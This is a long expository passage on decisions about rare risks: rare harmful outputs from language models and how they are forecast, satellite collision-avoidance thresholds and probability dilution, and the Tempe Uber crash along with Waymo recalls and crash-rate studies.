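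They also trained a 9-billion-parameter model for ten steps. Its accuracy fell from 78.7% to 75.3% with the mismatch, but rose to 84.2% with the correction and to 84.0% without truncation. Some of that gain may be recovery, because the starting model had already trained for 20 steps with the mismatch.

Applying the same truncation in the update as in the sampling works as a correction. Reweighting each sampled token by the ratio of its probabilities in the update and in sampling left 98% of the effect in place, because reweighting cannot account for tokens that were never drawn. Another option is to turn off truncation during training, as in the experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026). In a survey by Wang and colleagues, 7 of the 55 systems with published details of sampling during training had an uncorrected mismatch between sampling and update.

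### Rare outputs across many queries

Users of some current models can no longer choose the cutoff. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Anthropic's model ignores users' temperature, top-p and top-k settings. Where users can change these settings, a safety test at one setting may not predict the model's behavior at another.

Even with fixed settings, a test can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful once in a million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has a 1% chance of revealing it. Over a billion queries, it would happen about 1,000 times.

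*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) defines its problem as estimating how often a model's output has some property when its inputs come from a known distribution. In practice, random testing can't distinguish a property with probability 10⁻¹⁰ from one with probability 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost certainly find no outputs with either property.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities of about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ by splitting the rare event into stages. Suppose one input in 100 brings the model partway to a harmful output, one in 100 of those brings it closer, and one in 100 of those produces it. Multiplying the three gives one in a million, and each stage is common enough to measure with a few thousand samples. The paper also proposes a way to score such estimates, since an underestimate can lead to a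 missed failure and an overestimate to effort wasted on a false alarm.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how language models will behave across many more queries than they test. For each test query, they estimate the probability of a particular behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. They find that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries.

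Suppose the highest probability that any single query produces the behaviour is one in a million among 1,000 queries and one in 100,000 among 10,000. If the trend continues, ten million queries will include one with a 1% chance of producing it. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. These forecasts assume that later queries resemble the tested ones, but people looking for harmful answers may ask very different questions.

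Truncation does little to prevent these events. In the 2024 study of rare outputs, the model always produces its most probable token, which is the strictest truncation possible. Rare outputs still occur, because unusual inputs can make a harmful token the most probable one.

A harmful sentence can also be very improbable without containing any improbable tokens. If it has twenty tokens with a probability of 50% each, its probability is about one in a million, yet every common truncation rule would keep all twenty. If the sampler drops 5% of the probability at each step and scales up the rest, the sentence becomes nearly three times as likely.

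## The operating record of satellite collision avoidance

Satellite operators also have to act on probabilities too small to check by testing, and every decision to act uses fuel and working time. A conjunction is a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. If the computed probability of a collision exceeds a threshold, usually 1 in 10,000, the operator moves the satellite. Hejduk and Snow (2024) recall in *Setting the Bar for the Replacement of the Probability of Collision Metric* that operators once had only the predicted miss distance. They didn't know how accurate it was, so they had to set large safety distances, which caused so many false alarms that they assessed conjunctions only in special circumstances. Researchers developed the collision probability for the Space Shuttle in the early 1990s, and almost every operator now uses it.

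### From a close approach to a decision

1. A US Space Force squadron compares the satellite's predicted path with those of the objects in its catalogue, once every eight hours. It typically finds a conjunction about a week ahead.
2. The operator receives the predicted positions of both objects at their closest approach, with a covariance matrix for each that describes the likely size of the position error in every direction.
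3. The operator adds the two matrices to get the uncertainty in the objects' relative position.
4. The objects usually pass each other so fast that their relative path is almost a straight line. The operator can therefore ignore the direction of travel and work in the plane at right angles to it.
5. The objects collide if they pass within R of each other in this plane, where R is their combined radius. The operator centres a two-dimensional bell curve on the estimated relative position, and the collision probability is the share of that curve within R of zero separation.

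If the uncertainty has the same standard deviation S in every direction, and S is several times R, the result is close to

P ≈ (R²/2S²) · exp(−D²/2S²)

where D is the estimated miss distance. Suppose the combined radius is 5 m and S is 100 m. An estimated miss of 200 m gives a probability of 1.7 in 10,000, so the operator moves. An estimated miss of 250 m gives about 0.5 in 10,000, so the satellite stays on course. The dividing line is at about 225 m.

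NASA (2026) recommends a manoeuvre threshold of 1 in 10,000 in the August 2026 edition of its collision avoidance handbook, and advises moving whenever the estimated miss distance is smaller than the combined radius of the two objects. NASA's own analysts start to pay attention at 1 in 10 million. The manoeuvre should bring the probability down to about 3 in a million, because the benefit over a satellite's lifetime levels off below that. It must not push any other conjunction above the threshold. The operator should act only on data good enough to support a decision, since a manoeuvre planned from bad data can make a collision more likely. The handbook considers severity only if there are too many conjunctions to avoid, in which case it suggests a threshold ten times higher for collisions that would create little debris.

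The operator also has to choose when to decide. An early manoeuvre can be smaller, but the collision probability often falls below the threshold as new tracking data come in, and then no manoeuvre is needed. Hejduk and Snow counted how often the probability exceeded the threshold for NASA spacecraft at 600 to 800 km between 2018 and 2023. The rate was 2.1 times per spacecraft per year three days before the approach, but only 0.95 times when half a day remained. Waiting didn't help at 350 to 500 km, where air drag makes orbits harder to predict and the rate rose from 6.9 to 8.1.

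Two teams can have different probabilities for the same conjunction at the same moment. According to *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, NASA analysts can recompute an orbit as soon as new tracking arrives, while the US Defense Department produces about three updates a day. NASA's result can therefore be several hours more current. If the probability is near the threshold, one team could call for a manoeuvre while the other's latest figure is still below it.

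### Why poorer data can lower the computed risk

*Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) illustrates an awkward property of the probability formula using an estimated miss distance of five times the combined radius. The table applies the paper's figures to two objects with a combined radius of 5 m and an estimated miss distance of 25 m.

| Relative uncertainty, S/R | Uncertainty, S | Computed probability | Above 1 in 10,000? |
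|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 8 m | 0.002 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 17.5 m | 0.015 | Yes |
| 20 | 100 m | 0.001 | Yes |
| 160 | 800 m | 0.00002 | No |

With very good data, the operator can be fairly sure that the objects will miss each other. As the uncertainty grows, more of the bell curve reaches the collision disc and the probability rises. It peaks when S is about 0.7 times the estimated miss. Beyond that point the curve spreads so widely that less of it lies inside the disc, and the probability falls. This is called probability dilution. In the last row, the operator leaves the satellite where it is because the tracking is bad.

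Hejduk, Snow and Newman, in *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, compare the situation to a large car park. If one car is near the left edge and another is near the right, they are certainly not side by side. If we know only that both are somewhere in the car park, they are probably not side by side, but only because few pairs of cars are, and a closer look might find them in adjacent spaces.

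Balch and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to applying it to uncertainty in tracking data. Suppose two satellites are on a certain collision course, and one is tumbling, so it can fire its thruster only in a random direction. A stronger push makes a collision less likely because it changes where the satellite goes, whereas worse tracking data change only what the operator knows.

### Real collisions that the rule would miss

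To see how dilution affects safety, suppose two objects are on course for a direct hit. Tracking errors will still produce an estimated miss distance, averaging 125 m when S is 100 m. Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, point out that such errors make objects look farther apart on average than they are. They conclude that the usual calculation tends to understate the risk, and more so as the uncertainty grows.

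The share of direct hits that a threshold T would catch follows in a few steps. Let p = exp(−D²/2S²), which is the chance that a direct hit would produce an estimated miss of D or more. Over many direct hits, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The computed collision probability is p · R²/2S², so it exceeds T only when p is above 2T(S/R)². The threshold therefore catches a share of

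1 − 2T(S/R)²

or none at all if this is negative. Morris, Hejduk and Newman, in *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, use a version of this formula that also covers uncertainties that differ by direction. The table shows its results for three thresholds. NASA's analysts used the one in the first column for high-risk events when Balch and colleagues wrote, and SpaceX uses the one in the last.

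| Relative uncertainty, S/R | 4.4 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 98% | 99.99% |
| 20 | 65% | 92% | 99.98% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 99.85% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 99.4% |

Balch and colleagues calculated the 91% and 65% figures by simulation, and found that the detection rate at the first threshold drops to zero once the relative uncertainty exceeds about 34. For a combined radius of 5 m, that means an uncertainty of 170 m. They report that uncertainties usually run to hundreds of metres, and to kilometres more than a week ahead. When the uncertainty is that large, even an estimated miss distance of zero would not trigger a manoeuvre under a rule based on probability alone.

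Morris and colleagues averaged the formula over the actual conjunctions of three spacecraft between 2021 and 2024, using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day ahead. The same rule would have detected 71% of direct hits on the Terra satellite and 70% on NOAA-20, but only 39% on the Fermi space telescope. These rates are calculated, since none of the spacecraft was on course for a known direct hit, and they assume that the covariance matrices are right.

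### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues trace the problem to the rule that the probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must add up to one, so any probability not assigned to a collision is assigned to safety. At a relative uncertainty of 10, the computed probability of safety is at least 99.5% for any tracking data, even if the objects are about to collide.

Their theorem generalizes this. Suppose an analyst uses data to put a probability distribution over an unknown quantity with true value θ, and the distribution has a density with a finite peak. Then for any α and q between 0 and 1, there is a set of values A that does not contain θ, such that

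P(the analyst gives A a probability of at least 1 − α) ≥ q

With α = 0.1% and q = 99.9%, for example, there is always a false statement that the analyst will be at least 99.9% sure of, 99.9% of the time. The proof uses a small region around the true value. Because the density is finite, a small enough region almost always gets a very low probability. The false statement that the value lies outside this region then gets a very high probability.

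The theorem alone doesn't show that any practical question is affected, and Balch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would normally ask about a region drawn around the unknown truth. But a satellite operator has to ask about the collision disc, which is very small compared with the uncertainty. The theorem matters here because of the detection rates.

A Bayesian can object that these detection rates are the wrong measure. They show how often the data would reveal a collision if one were going to happen, but the operator wants to know how likely a collision is, given the data. Almost all conjunctions end in a miss, so a low probability may be right when the data are poor.

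Suppose 20,000 conjunctions each have a relative uncertainty of 100 and an estimated miss distance of zero, which gives each a computed collision probability of 1 in 20,000. If that figure matches the real frequency, about one of them will end in a collision. An operator with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 won't act on any of them, and so will miss every collision of this kind even though the probabilities are accurate. But preventing that one collision would take 20,000 manoeuvres, so the low detection rate doesn't by itself prove that the threshold is wrong.

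Whether the figure matches the real frequency depends on the prior, the distribution that the analyst assumes before seeing the data. Morris and colleagues show that the standard calculation is equivalent to applying Bayes' theorem with a prior that treats every relative position as equally likely. Nobody has shown that real misses are distributed that way, though the assumption may be a fair description of ignorance. Morris and colleagues tried to estimate a more realistic prior from the Hubble Space Telescope's conjunctions, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their own implementation. Balch and colleagues agree that a prior based on real frequencies would let a Bayesian control the collision rate, but doubt that one will be available soon.

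Their alternative is to draw a region around each object that should contain its true position with a stated confidence, and to move the satellite whenever the regions overlap. If the regions extend to four standard deviations, this rule misses at most 0.227% of real collisions, provided the errors are Gaussian and unbiased. Poorer data make the regions larger, so the operator has to move the satellite more often.

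### NASA's case for staying on course

Hejduk, Snow and Newman defend the ordinary rule by arguing that an operator should not manoeuvre when the evidence is unclear. A thruster can stick, and a science mission loses data until the satellite returns to its normal orbit. They therefore assume a miss unless good data show a probability above the threshold, and treat a diluted probability like any other.

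Hejduk and colleagues also argue from the debris that nobody can track. By the estimates they cite, about 500,000 objects in orbit are at least 1 cm across, large enough to end most missions, and the catalogue contains about 22,000 of them. Operators already accept the risk from the other 95%. If a new radar detects one of those objects but can't locate it precisely, the satellite is in no more danger than before, so they see no reason why it should now have to move.

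Researchers tested three rules on about 11,000 conjunctions of twelve NASA spacecraft from 2017 and 2018 to measure the added burden of greater caution. The ordinary rule acts when the computed probability exceeds 1 in 10,000. The maximum-probability rule shrinks the uncertainty until the probability peaks, and acts if that peak exceeds the same threshold. The ellipse rule acts if the 95% confidence region for the relative position touches the collision disc. The table shows how many actions each rule would have required, counting only conjunctions affected by dilution.

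| Time of decision | Ordinary rule | Maximum probability | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day ahead | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days ahead | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days ahead | 59 | 111 | 378 |

One day ahead, the maximum-probability rule more than doubled the number of actions, and the ellipse rule increased it tenfold. Hejduk and colleagues thought operators might manage the smaller increase at the time, but not once new radars enlarged the catalogue.

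The later count by Hejduk and Snow is more favourable to the maximum-probability rule. One day ahead, spacecraft at 600 to 800 km had 1.1 conjunctions a year above the ordinary threshold and another 1.1 that only the maximum-probability rule would have flagged. At 350 to 500 km, the figures were 7.8 and 3.5. Hejduk and Snow now think operators could probably handle these increases. An ellipse rule set at three standard deviations would have required 78 actions a year in the higher band and 247 in the lower, which they consider out of the question. The commercial service Satcat already reports both the ordinary and maximum probabilities for diluted conjunctions, according to its *risk metrics* documentation.

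Balch and colleagues reply that NASA's position promotes "an ill-advised tolerance to blind risk", because its measure doesn't distinguish a conjunction that is known to be safe from one that nobody understands. They concede that present tracking may not allow both an acceptable collision risk and an acceptable number of manoeuvres. The appeal to untracked debris does seem weak, because an operator that can't avoid most of the danger still has reason to avoid the rest. The burden of manoeuvres is a much better argument, but the counts measure only that burden. As Hejduk and Snow point out, collisions are so rare that nobody can measure how many each rule would miss.

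Morris and colleagues also describe using p itself as the trigger. An operator that moves whenever p is at least 1 in 10,000 will catch 99.99% of direct hits at any level of uncertainty, but a preliminary NASA estimate is that this would increase manoeuvres about eightfold. A trigger of 10% would still catch 90%, more than the ordinary rule did for any of their three spacecraft. With an uncertainty of 100 m, the operator would move for estimated misses below 215 m, close to the ordinary rule's 225 m. With an uncertainty of 500 m, it would move for estimated misses below about 1.1 km, while the ordinary rule would never trigger a move on the probability alone. Morris and colleagues don't report how many manoeuvres the 10% trigger would require.

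NASA's 2026 handbook keeps the ordinary rule. It describes the alternatives as generally more conservative and encourages operators who want less risk to use them.

### Risk that builds up below the threshold

A threshold for each conjunction doesn't limit a satellite's total collision risk, much as a limit on each time step didn't cap the risk of a robot's whole trip. If a satellite has 100 conjunctions, each with a 5 in 100,000 chance of collision, the total risk is about 0.5%, even though none of them triggers a manoeuvre.

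Morris and colleagues added up these risks for Hubble from 2021 to 2024, treating the conjunctions as independent. The total was about 1.2%, based on the last data before each approach. Hubble can't manoeuvre, so they then calculated how much the usual rule would have reduced the risk if Hubble could. They took the data available one day ahead and replaced every probability above 1 in 10,000 with 3.1 in a million, the level NASA aims for after a manoeuvre. This removed only 32% of the computed total. Almost all the rest came from conjunctions below the threshold.

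The same calculation gave reductions of 91% for Terra, 67% for NOAA-20 and 46% for Fermi. Terra's 91% is much higher than the 71% of direct hits that the rule would have detected. Dilution probably explains part of the gap, because a conjunction with poor data adds little to the computed total even if it is dangerous.

Morris and colleagues warn against reading these totals as frequencies. The totals depend on the assumption that every relative position is equally likely beforehand, so Hubble's does not mean that 12 out of every 1,000 telescopes like it would suffer a collision over the same period. The team compared two satellites' totals with results from a standard model that treats debris like the molecules of a gas. The two methods agreed for NOAA-20, but for ICESat-2 the total was far higher than the model's result, so at least one method must be wrong there. The 32% is therefore a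 share of the computed risk, and the share of real collisions that manoeuvres would have prevented could be quite different.

### Starlink's lower threshold

The largest published record of avoidance manoeuvres comes from Starlink, SpaceX's network of internet satellites. In a filing of 1 July to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) reports that its satellites move when the collision probability exceeds 3 in 10 million. That is about 330 times stricter than the usual threshold, and SpaceX also applies criteria based on miss distance. Its satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres from December 2025 to May 2026. The two generations of satellites made 65,137 and 142,015 of these, averaging about 36 and 46 per satellite per year.

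The number of manoeuvres is a poor guide to how many collisions they prevented. The computed probabilities would add up to 0.06 collisions if every manoeuvre had responded to a probability just above 3 in 10 million, and to about 21 if every one had responded to a probability of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX doesn't publish the distribution of these probabilities. The filing does show that a threshold far below the usual one can work in practice, at least for an operator whose satellites avoid collisions automatically.

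A much lower threshold also reduces the harm from dilution, as the last column of the detection table shows. But it protects less against the opposite error. SpaceX complains that some operators publish "unrealistic or overly optimistic covariances", which understate the uncertainty in their predictions. If the combined radius is 5 m, and the estimated miss and the true uncertainty are both 100 m, the collision probability is 7.6 in 10,000. If the other operator claims an uncertainty of 20 m, the computed probability falls to about 1 in 7 million, below even SpaceX's threshold. A criterion based on miss distance could still catch this case.

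SpaceX lists 22 events in which a satellite failed to reduce the risk as intended. In 19 of them, the predictions for the other object were too poor, inconsistent or late. Five of those 19 involved newly launched satellites that nobody had screened properly, and five involved a single object with long booms that radar tracks badly. In the remaining three of the 22, an outage at Space-Track, the website that distributes conjunction warnings, delayed the messages. A stricter threshold wouldn't have prevented any of these failures, because the satellites already had a reason to move but lacked usable information in time.

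The gap between thresholds may also let other operators leave avoidance manoeuvres to SpaceX. As two satellites approach and the tracking improves, the collision probability will usually pass 3 in 10 million well before it reaches 1 in 10,000. SpaceX then moves its satellite, so an operator with the usual threshold never has to. Apart from cases covered by agreements, SpaceX counted fewer than 20 manoeuvres by other satellites to avoid its own in the six months, while its satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid one Chinese satellite. The filing does not suggest that anyone exploits this on purpose, and it attributes many of the bad predictions to unreliable thrusters and badly planned manoeuvres.

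### Comparing counts after a threshold change

SpaceX says it now uses an even more conservative threshold, so its latest manoeuvre count is not directly comparable with counts made under an earlier one. A stricter threshold produces more manoeuvres even if nothing in orbit has changed. With a combined radius of 5 m and an uncertainty of 100 m, a satellite using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 moves when the estimated miss distance is below 225 m. At 3 in 10 million, it moves when the estimate is below 408 m. If estimated misses are spread evenly over the encounter plane, the number of manoeuvres is proportional to the area of a circle with that radius, so it rises 3.3-fold. The detection rate for direct hits rises from 92% to 99.98%.

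No fixed correction factor can remove this effect, because it depends on data quality. If the uncertainty is 400 m, the probability cannot reach 1 in 10,000, so the first threshold produces no manoeuvres, while the second produces one for every estimated miss below about 1.3 km. Better tracking, more satellites, more debris and stronger solar activity would also change the number of manoeuvres between two reports.

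Starlink's 36 to 46 manoeuvres per satellite per year also cannot be compared directly with the 7.8 conjunctions above the usual threshold that Hejduk and Snow found for NASA spacecraft at 350 to 500 km, because the satellites, years and rules all differ. Hejduk and Snow could compare rules within their own study because they applied each one to the same stored conjunctions. SpaceX would allow a similar comparison if it reported how many of its 207,152 manoeuvres followed a collision probability above 1 in 10,000.

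## Crash investigations of automated vehicles

A self-driving car has seconds to decide how to avoid a collision, whereas a satellite operator usually has days to decide what to do about a close approach. The people around the car can also change direction at any moment. The car's software detects an object with cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), assigns it to a class such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian, and tracks its position and speed. It then predicts a small set of likely paths for the object and looks for a route that avoids them.

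Suppose a person is walking along the pavement, and the software assigns a probability of 90% to walking on, 8% to stopping and 2% to stepping into the road. A planner with an explicit probability cutoff would ignore the third path, whether it keeps only the two most likely paths or drops every path below 5%. But if the designers never listed stepping into the road as something a pedestrian might do, that path has no probability at all, and keeping more paths would not add it. An object that fits none of the software's classes causes similar trouble, because the software has no typical behaviour on which to base a prediction. Even a correctly predicted danger may have no effect if the car waits for confirmation before it brakes.

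### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had modified to drive itself on mapped routes, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also describes the rules the software followed.

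The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no assigned goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no assigned goal either. The software could still predict that they would cross, but only from their observed movement, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions.

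The woman was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
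| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible, and the software classified the situation as an emergency for the first time. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

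The braking rules added a further delay of one second in emergencies, defined as situations in which preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and it did not warn the operator. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might make the car brake or swerve violently. After the delay, the software would brake at its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. In this case braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, at 39 mph.

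Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. With jerk limited to 5 m/s³, the brakes would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum permitted force, so the car would still have been travelling at about 35 mph at impact. Uber later removed the delay and raised the limit to 20 m/s³. By the same rough calculation, those changes would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph.

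Predicting the woman's path earlier would have helped far more. After the crash, Uber changed its software to include crossing outside a crosswalk among pedestrians' possible goals and to keep an object's past positions when it reclassified the object. In the company's own simulation, the revised software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time to avoid her.

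Other protections had failed or were missing. The Volvo's emergency braking was switched off during automated driving, partly because its radar and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The operator had been streaming a television programme and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors.

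The record shows a design omission rather than an explicit probability cutoff. Nobody appears to have calculated the chance of a pedestrian crossing there and dismissed it as too small. Operators had occasionally met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for it. The one-second delay is closer to a cutoff, since it was meant to avoid reacting to probable false alarms. NASA similarly accepts some collision risk to avoid needless manoeuvres, but Uber's trigger was the braking required rather than a probability.

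### Later recalls and investigations

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a turning lane, with the pickup sticking out into the next lane. The tow truck didn't stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the risk to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and describes such encounters as "exceptionally rare".

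The recall report contains no mention of a probability cutoff, and its field for the cause of the defect reads "not reported". The software may have had no model of a vehicle towed at an angle, or it may have had one and assigned it too low a probability. The two collisions were not independent, because both cars ran the same software and met the same truck. Anyone who assumed independence would have wrongly thought the pair almost impossible.

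Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other for junctions where a person directs traffic. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles and that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, state officials said that three cars had driven into construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to pass a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo said the closed-lane problem arose in unusual circumstances and reported no collisions or injuries from it. These accounts don't explain how the software made its decisions, so they don't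 show that it applied a probability cutoff or left out a specific possibility.

After its cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past stopped school buses with red lights flashing and stop arms out, Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began examining whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully installed the new software. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The public account again does not show that the software applied a probability cutoff or omitted the hazard, and stopped school buses are common enough that a low estimated probability seems an unlikely explanation.

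### Crash rates of driverless fleets

These failures come from a fleet that crashes much less often than human drivers do. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in four cities from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read each account and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. With only 64 crashes, chance alone could put the true reduction anywhere from about 60% to 76%.

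IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the overall human rate, a driver would have about two crashes in that distance, so one more or fewer would change the result greatly. The study excluded freeways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver, so it doesn't cover the closed-lane problem.

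Waymo reports that over 270 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, and 93% fewer in which a pedestrian was hurt. The first figure is close to the 81% that IIHS found for injury crashes, but the two are not independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage data and on crash reports that the company files. Insurance claims are a more independent check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury.

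Only Waymo publishes enough mileage to compare crashes per mile. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, therefore compared the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and can include every company. Jang assembled 2,450 incidents from federal records and compared those from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 23% to 46% as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% as large. A smaller share doesn't by itself mean a lower rate, though IIHS found that Waymo had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile.

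Jang also found that the companies' written accounts often leave out important facts. The accounts never mention the police in at least 46% of the incidents where another part of the record names a police agency, and they omit at least 18% of the airbag deployments recorded elsewhere. Teoh and colleagues checked the airbag data separately but relied on the written accounts for much else, so their count of 64 may be somewhat low. It would have to be more than three times as high to match the human rate.

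A low overall crash rate can hide a serious gap in what the software predicts. If a Waymo car met a truck towed at an angle once every ten million miles and hit it every time, that would add 0.1 crashes per million miles, too few to stand out in the IIHS figures. Deaths are even harder to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for their study period, but 50 million miles without one shows only that the rate is probably below six per 100 million miles. US drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

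### Unrecorded near misses and false alarms

The Tempe data show exactly when the software discarded the woman's earlier positions. This detail, which a crash rate could not have provided, pointed to a specific repair. The data don't show how often the same fault had occurred without a crash. Uber's cars had completed the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. On some of those trips, the software may have misclassified people in the same way, but they stepped back or an attentive operator intervened. The cars had cameras, but supervisors told the NTSB that they rarely reviewed the video.

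The benefits of the braking delay are equally hard to measure, because the NTSB's account doesn't give the number of needless emergency stops the delay prevented. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 emergency alarms were false, and each needless stop had a 1 in 500 chance of causing a rear-end collision. Acting on every alarm would then cause about two rear-end collisions for each real emergency. That might still be worthwhile if the real emergencies were likely to be fatal, but the designer would need all of these figures to decide. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, although it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

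Fleet data can indirectly show whether automated cars brake needlessly, because a car that often stops for no reason should be rear-ended more often. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven ones. This is evidence against a large problem, at least for Waymo, but the comparison omits needless stops that did not lead to a crash. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not near misses or mileage, and since June 2025 they have exempted many minor collisions that companies previously had to report.
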